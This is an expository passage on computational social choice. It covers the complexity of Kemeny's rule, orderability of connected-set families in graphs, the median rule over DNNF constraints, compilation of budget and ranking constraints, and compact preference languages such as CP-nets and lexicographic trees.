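The one natural case is Kemeny's rule, which chooses a ranking of the candidates with the fewest disagreements with the ballots. Each ballot adds one disagreement for every pair of candidates it orders differently from the ranking. A candidate wins if they are at the top of a ranking with the fewest disagreements. Testing whether a candidate wins is Θ₂ᵖ-complete when ballots are listed individually and Δ₂ᵖ-complete when each distinct ballot is given with a count. Θ₂ᵖ is defined like Δ₂ᵖ but allows only logarithmically many NP queries.

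An algorithm can find the smallest number of disagreements by binary search, asking an NP question at each step. The witness for each question is a ranking of the candidates, which is short in both formats. A million listed ballots over 40 candidates produce at most 780 million disagreements, so 30 questions are enough, which is about the logarithm of the input length. When ballots are given with counts, the search can need many more questions relative to the input length, but this matters only if the counts are far larger than any electorate. For example, three distinct ballots with 100-digit counts take fewer than 2,000 bits to write down, but the search may need about 340 questions.

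Weighted voters are different because a voter's weight cannot be split. Sixteen identical voters can divide into two groups of eight, but three voters with weights 10, 5 and 1 cannot divide into two groups of equal weight. For any fixed number of candidates and a given scoring rule, it takes polynomial time to decide whether a group of unweighted voters can make a candidate win, even if the other ballots are given as counts. With weighted voters, the problem is NP-complete for every scoring rule except plurality and the trivial rule that gives all candidates the same score.

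### Complexity and length of witness

In the table, "short" means polynomial in the length of the compact input. The explicit entries for games apply when all payoffs are written out.

| Problem | Explicit input | Compact input | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a simple game | P | coNP-complete | short: two coalitions |
| Strategy-proofness of a choice rule | P | coNP-complete | short: one combination of types and one false report |
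| Existence of an obviously strategy-proof mechanism | P | coNP-complete | short for no-answers: a dead end |
| Existence of an efficient, envy-free allocation | P for a fixed number of agents | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | short: one allocation |
| Existence of an outcome unbeaten by majority, CP-nets | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | short: one outcome |
| Existence of a Condorcet winner | P | PCW-complete | short: one outcome, or a list of blocking outcomes |
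| Existence of a strictly dominant strategy | P | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | short: one strategy |
| Existence of a choice of actions without worst responses, fixed number of actions | P | NP-complete | short: one action per player |
| Existence of a pure equilibrium, exponentially many actions | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | short: one action per player |
| Kemeny winner, only the ballots compressed | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | short: rankings of the candidates |
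| Exact value of a zero-sum game | P | EXP-complete | exponential: probabilities, found by linear programming |
| Existence of a two-player equilibrium with guaranteed payoffs | NP-complete | NEXP-complete | exponential: probabilities |
| Lifting a given ranking to a complete ranking of the sets | NP-complete | NEXP-complete | exponential: a ranking of the sets |

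## Restricted descriptions that keep problems tractable

The NEXP-hardness proofs need circuits that can encode any formula as a family of sets. Many useful description languages are not expressive enough for this. Their descriptions can still be exponentially shorter than the families they describe, but these families have a structure that algorithms can exploit.

### Connected parts of a graph

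Suppose research groups divide the rooms of a new building, and each group must receive a non-empty *connected* set of rooms, meaning one in which people can walk from any room to any other without leaving the set. A graph with a vertex for each room and an edge between any two adjoining rooms describes the family of allowed sets. For 40 rooms, the graph takes 780 bits, one for each pair of rooms, while the family can contain more than a trillion sets.

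Maly, Truszczyński and Woltran (2019), in *Preference Orders on Families of Sets*, determined which of these families are orderable for dominance and strict independence:

- The family is strongly orderable exactly when the graph is a forest, which is a graph without cycles.
- It is weakly orderable exactly when two colours are enough to colour the vertices so that every edge joins different colours.

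An algorithm can check either condition in one pass through the graph. Strong orderability is Π₂ᵖ-complete for explicit families and NEXP-hard for circuits. Requiring only a partial order makes the problem easier for explicit families, but in the graph case both conditions stay the same.

Two graphs with four vertices lie on opposite sides of the line. In the star, vertex 1 is joined to 2, 3 and 4, so there are 11 connected sets. For the ranking in which higher numbers are better, this order satisfies both axioms:

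{1} ≺ {1,2} ≺ {2} ≺ {1,3} ≺ {1,2,3} ≺ {3} ≺ {1,4} ≺ {1,2,4} ≺ {1,3,4} ≺ {1,2,3,4} ≺ {4}.

The order follows a rule that works for every forest and every ranking of the objects. The rule compares two sets object by object, from best to worst, by whether each set contains the object and how many of the object's neighbours it also contains. At the first object where the sets differ, the set that contains the object ranks higher. If that doesn't separate them, the set with fewer of the object's neighbours ranks higher.

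Adding a new best object improves a set. In a forest, a new worst object x is joined to only one member of the set, because a second neighbour would close a cycle. That member gains a neighbour, and since it is better than x, the set gets worse. Having only one neighbour in each set also gives strict independence. If x has the same neighbour in two sets, that member's neighbour count rises by one in both. Otherwise each neighbour belongs to only one of the two sets, so its count doesn't affect the comparison.

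The other graph is a ring of four rooms, 1–2–3–4–1. Its connected sets are all non-empty subsets except {1,3} and {2,4}.

1. {1} ≺ {1,2} ≺ {1,2,3}, by dominance, and so {1,4} ≺ {1,2,3,4}, adding 4.
2. {2,3,4} ≺ {3,4} ≺ {4}, by dominance, and so {1,2,3,4} ≺ {1,4}, adding 1.

The same contradiction arises on every cycle. On a triangle, it gives the four-line proof that dominance and strict independence are incompatible for three objects.

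The ring is still weakly orderable. Suppose a voter ranks rooms 1 and 3, the small rooms, below rooms 2 and 4, the large ones. To compare two sets, she finds the best large room that only one of them contains and prefers the set with that room. If the sets have the same large rooms, she finds the worst small room that only one of them contains and prefers the set without it. Any room that extends a connected set is next to a room of the other size already in the set, so a new best room must be large and a new worst room must be small. Adding a new best room therefore improves the set and adding a new worst room makes it worse, which gives dominance. Adding the same room to both sets doesn't change which rooms they differ in, which gives strict independence.

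Removing sets from a strongly orderable family leaves it strongly orderable, so a family is also strongly orderable if all its sets are connected in some forest. For example, every committee that includes candidate 1 is connected in the star with candidate 1 at its centre. If a statute makes one named candidate compulsory, the permitted committees therefore form a strongly orderable family, whatever else the statute forbids. The town's statute requires candidate 1 *or* candidate 2, so this guarantee no longer applies, as with the committees that must contain a or b.

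The forest condition is not necessary for such smaller families. The sets {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} do not fit any forest, but they are strongly orderable because they all have the same size.

Replacing strict independence with plain independence makes few additional graphs strongly orderable. Single cycles become strongly orderable, as does every graph with at most five vertices. Two cycles that share one vertex are still not strongly orderable if either cycle has four or more vertices. Maly and colleagues leave some graphs unclassified.

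A designer who describes the alternatives by a forest can thus guarantee every voter a lifted ranking, and a computer can compare any two sets without writing the ranking out. But this limits the designer to a narrow range of families. Even a corridor around a courtyard breaks the guarantee, although forbidding shares that cross one chosen doorway turns the ring into a path and restores it.

### Combining opinions on linked questions

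In judgment aggregation, taking the majority answer to each question can produce a combination that the constraint forbids. Suppose three projects cost 1 each, the budget is 2, and each of three voters supports a different pair. Every project then has two of the three votes, but funding all three costs 3.

The *median rule* instead chooses an allowed combination of answers with the fewest total disagreements across all voters and questions. If the constraint can be any formula, computing the rule's outcome is Θ₂ᵖ-hard. Ronald de Haan's *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for constraints written as a DNNF, whose AND gates combine parts that share no variables.

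Suppose nine voters fill a committee from six candidates. At least one of the lawyers 1, 2 and 3 must serve, and the siblings 4, 5 and 6 must not all serve:

$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_4 \lor \lnot x_5 \lor \lnot x_6)$.

This is a DNNF, because the two parts under the AND gate concern different candidates. The value of an answer is the number of votes for it minus the number for the majority answer:

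| Candidate | Yes votes | No votes | Value of yes | Value of no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The majority would seat all three siblings and no lawyer. The algorithm makes one pass from the inputs to the output. It gives each literal the value of its answer, takes the largest input at an OR gate and adds the inputs at an AND gate. The lawyers' gate and the siblings' gate each get −1, so the output gets −2. Tracing the choices back gives the committee {1,4,5}, which agrees with two fewer individual votes than the majority result.

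Adding at an AND gate is correct because its parts share no variables. The best choice of lawyers and the best choice of siblings always combine into one committee, and the sum never counts a candidate's votes twice. The two parts of "$x_1$ AND NOT $x_1$" share a variable, and adding would give −1 even though no committee satisfies the condition.

OR gates need no such restriction. If the chosen branch doesn't mention a candidate, that candidate can keep the majority answer, which has value 0. A combination that satisfies two branches appears twice, which would make a count wrong but doesn't change a maximum. DNNFs therefore allow fast optimization even though counting their satisfying assignments is hard.

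The language also has to suit the voting rule. Horn clauses, one of the two narrower languages in the table, have at most one unnegated variable, as in "if we hire both researchers, we need another office".

| Rule | What it chooses | Horn clauses | Clauses of two literals | DNNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | fewest disagreements with the voters | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | P | P |
| Slater | fewest departures from the majority answers | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | P | P |
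| Ranked agenda | answers in order of support, skipping any that conflict with earlier ones | P | P | P |
| Reversal scoring | highest score, where an answer counts for more if a voter would have to change more answers to reverse it | open in 2018 | open in 2018 | P |
| Young | the majority answers after removing as few voters as possible | open in 2018 | open in 2018 | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Max-Hamming | smallest disagreement with the most dissatisfied voter | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |

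If every clause has two literals, the number of voters is odd and each ballot is allowed, then the majority answers are also allowed. If one majority rejected the first literal of a clause and another rejected the second, some voter would belong to both majorities, and that voter's ballot would violate the clause. The town's statute consists of two such clauses, so under these conditions the town could seat every candidate whom a majority supports. However, two-literal clauses cannot express "at least one of three lawyers".

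No constraint language makes the Max-Hamming rule easy, because it is Θ₂ᵖ-hard even without a constraint.

### Compiling the constraint before the vote

Any constraint has an equivalent DNNF, so a designer can write the constraint as a list of clauses and compile it into a DNNF. Compilation may take exponential time or produce an exponentially large circuit, but it happens once, before anyone votes. The median, Slater, ranked agenda and reversal scoring rules then run in time polynomial in the size of the circuit.

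Compilation is fast if the graph that joins each variable to the clauses containing it resembles a tree. Treewidth, the usual measure of this resemblance, is 1 for trees and 2 for cycles. *A characterization of efficiently compilable constraint languages* (2023) addresses more generally which kinds of constraint compile efficiently.

According to *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (2026), the compilers C2D, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD produce DNNFs in which every OR gate has the form "if x then $N_1$, else $N_2$". The branches of such a gate never overlap, so the designer can also count the allowed outcomes quickly.

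A budget constraint can be encoded directly as a circuit, without a general compiler. De Haan's circuit has a node for each pair (i, j), where i is the number of projects already considered and j is the amount already spent. Funding the next project, at cost c, leads to node (i + 1, j + c), or to "reject" if j + c exceeds the budget. Not funding it leads to (i + 1, j). No path tests a project twice, so the circuit is a DNNF.

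The restricted circuit for a budget constraint grows with the value of the budget, not just its number of digits. For 40 projects and a budget of €5 million, counting in whole euros gives about 205 million nodes, while counting in units of €10,000 gives at most 20,541. A designer can therefore speed up the computation by rounding costs. Even with a budget as the only constraint, the Young and Max-Hamming rules remain Θ₂ᵖ-hard.

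Cities that let residents vote on public spending often add conditions, such as a spending limit for each category or a rule that one project requires another. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes a framework by Rey, Endriss and de Haan that accepts any condition expressible in propositional logic. Each condition may enlarge the DNNF. For example, a spending limit on one category requires a second running total in the nodes of the budget circuit.

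### Why rankings need large DNNFs

Voting over rankings is also a case of judgment aggregation, with one question for each pair of candidates ("is i above j?") and the constraint that the answers form a ranking. With 40 candidates, there are 780 questions, and 19,760 clauses of three literals are enough to exclude every cycle. The constraint can be written as a short list of clauses but not as a short DNNF.

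The complexity of Kemeny's rule already gave reason to expect this. With these questions, the median rule is Kemeny's rule, and deciding whether a candidate wins under it is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. If a polynomial-time algorithm could produce DNNFs for rankings, the median algorithm would solve this problem in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. If small DNNFs existed but were hard to find, hardwiring them into circuits for Kemeny's rule would still give every NP problem polynomial-size circuits.

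De Haan (2018), in *Expressing Linear Orders Requires Exponential-Size DNNFs*, proved a stronger result without either assumption. For some constant c > 0, every DNNF for the rankings of n candidates has size at least $2^{cn}$.

The proof covers the set of all n! rankings with *rectangles*. Each rectangle is built by dividing the pairs of candidates into two parts, each with at least a third of the pairs, and choosing a set of answer patterns for each part. The rectangle contains every combination of a chosen pattern from one part with a chosen pattern from the other. Because the inputs to an AND gate in a DNNF share no variables, a DNNF of size s for the rankings yields at most s rectangles that together contain exactly the n! rankings. The remaining step is to show that each rectangle is small.

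1. In any such division, there are at least n/400 triples of candidates, with no candidate in common, whose three pairs are split between the two parts. Let a, b, c be one of them, with the pair {a, c} in one part and the pairs {a, b} and {b, c} in the other.
2. Take any pattern that the rectangle uses for the part with {a, c}, and suppose it puts a above c. No pattern for the other part can then put c above b and b above a, since combining the two would give a cycle.
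3. The rectangle therefore contains no ranking with c above b above a. If the first pattern puts c above a, the missing order is a above b above c.
4. Each triple thus loses at least one of its six possible orders, so the rectangle contains at most a fraction $(5/6)^{n/400}$ of all rankings.

Covering all rankings takes at least $(6/5)^{n/400}$ rectangles, and the DNNF must be at least that large. This bound reaches 2 only at about 1,500 candidates, so the theorem describes how the size grows but gives little information about ordinary elections.

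For those, de Haan's matching construction is more informative. It has a node for each set of candidates who could hold the top places and, for each such set, a node for each remaining candidate who could be ranked next. With ten candidates, it represents all 3,628,800 rankings with 6,144 nodes, so the median algorithm is practical. With 40 candidates, it needs more than a trillion nodes.

A designer can keep the circuit small by asking only for the top k places, since the sets S then have at most k members. For 40 candidates and k = 3, there are 10,701 such sets. The circuit's size still grows as $n^{O(k)}$, and de Haan left open whether the exponent can grow more slowly than k.

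### Languages for the voters' preferences

A designer can also compress the ballots. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, Fargier and Mengin (2021) compare languages for preferences over combinations of features. In the most general one, a statement consists of a condition, a preferred value, a less preferred value and a list of features that don't matter for the comparison. Their example is a holiday planner who would rather leave now than next month, whatever the city and means of transport. If she leaves now, she prefers flying, and if she leaves later, she prefers driving.

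CP-nets, which Lukasiewicz and Malizia used for majority voting, have no such lists, so every comparison holds only if all other features are equal. A *lexicographic preference tree* puts the most important feature at the root and can have a different subtree for each of that feature's values. The first feature along a branch on which two outcomes differ determines which one is preferred. The planner's tree starts with the date, so any trip now beats any trip next month.

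| Question | General statements | CP-nets without circular dependencies | Lexicographic trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one given outcome at least as good as another? | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard | P |
| Is a given outcome better than all others? | PSPACE-complete | P | P |
| How many outcomes are better than a given one? | PSPACE-hard | not settled | P |
| Do two descriptions give the same preferences? | PSPACE-complete | P | coNP-hard |

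When ballots are trees, deciding a majority vote between two outcomes takes one walk down the tree per voter. With the CP-nets of Lukasiewicz and Malizia, the same decision is NP-complete. CP-nets are better suited to ordering short lists of proposals. An algorithm can quickly order such a list so that no outcome comes after a strictly worse one, even though deciding how two outcomes compare is NP-hard.

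The faster languages can need much longer descriptions, and some preferences they cannot express at all. Suppose one feature matters more than 20 other yes-or-no features. A single general statement can express this by listing the 20 features as irrelevant, but without such a list it takes $3^{20}$ statements, or about 3.5 billion. CP-nets cannot express it. They also need a table with $2^{20}$ rows if the preference on one feature depends on 20 others. Trees express relative importance easily, but some rankings require several features at one node, which must then rank all combinations of their values.

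*An extended knowledge compilation map* (Fargier, Mengel and Mengin, 2024) adds languages that sum scores over groups of features and studies operations on descriptions, such as fixing the value of a feature.

All these languages require voters to do more than rank the candidates. Maly considers learning a CP-net an unacceptable requirement in many cases, and notes that it is unclear whether the resulting rankings satisfy axioms such as dominance and independence.

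For simple trees, one can check directly whether the axioms hold. A tree that tests the candidates from best to worst and always ranks a committee with the candidate above one without satisfies strict independence. It violates dominance, because adding the worst candidate improves every committee. The voter's method for the ring of four rooms is also a lexicographic tree. It tests the large rooms from best to worst, ranking sets with the room higher, and then the small rooms from worst to best, ranking sets without the room higher. It satisfies both axioms on the connected sets.
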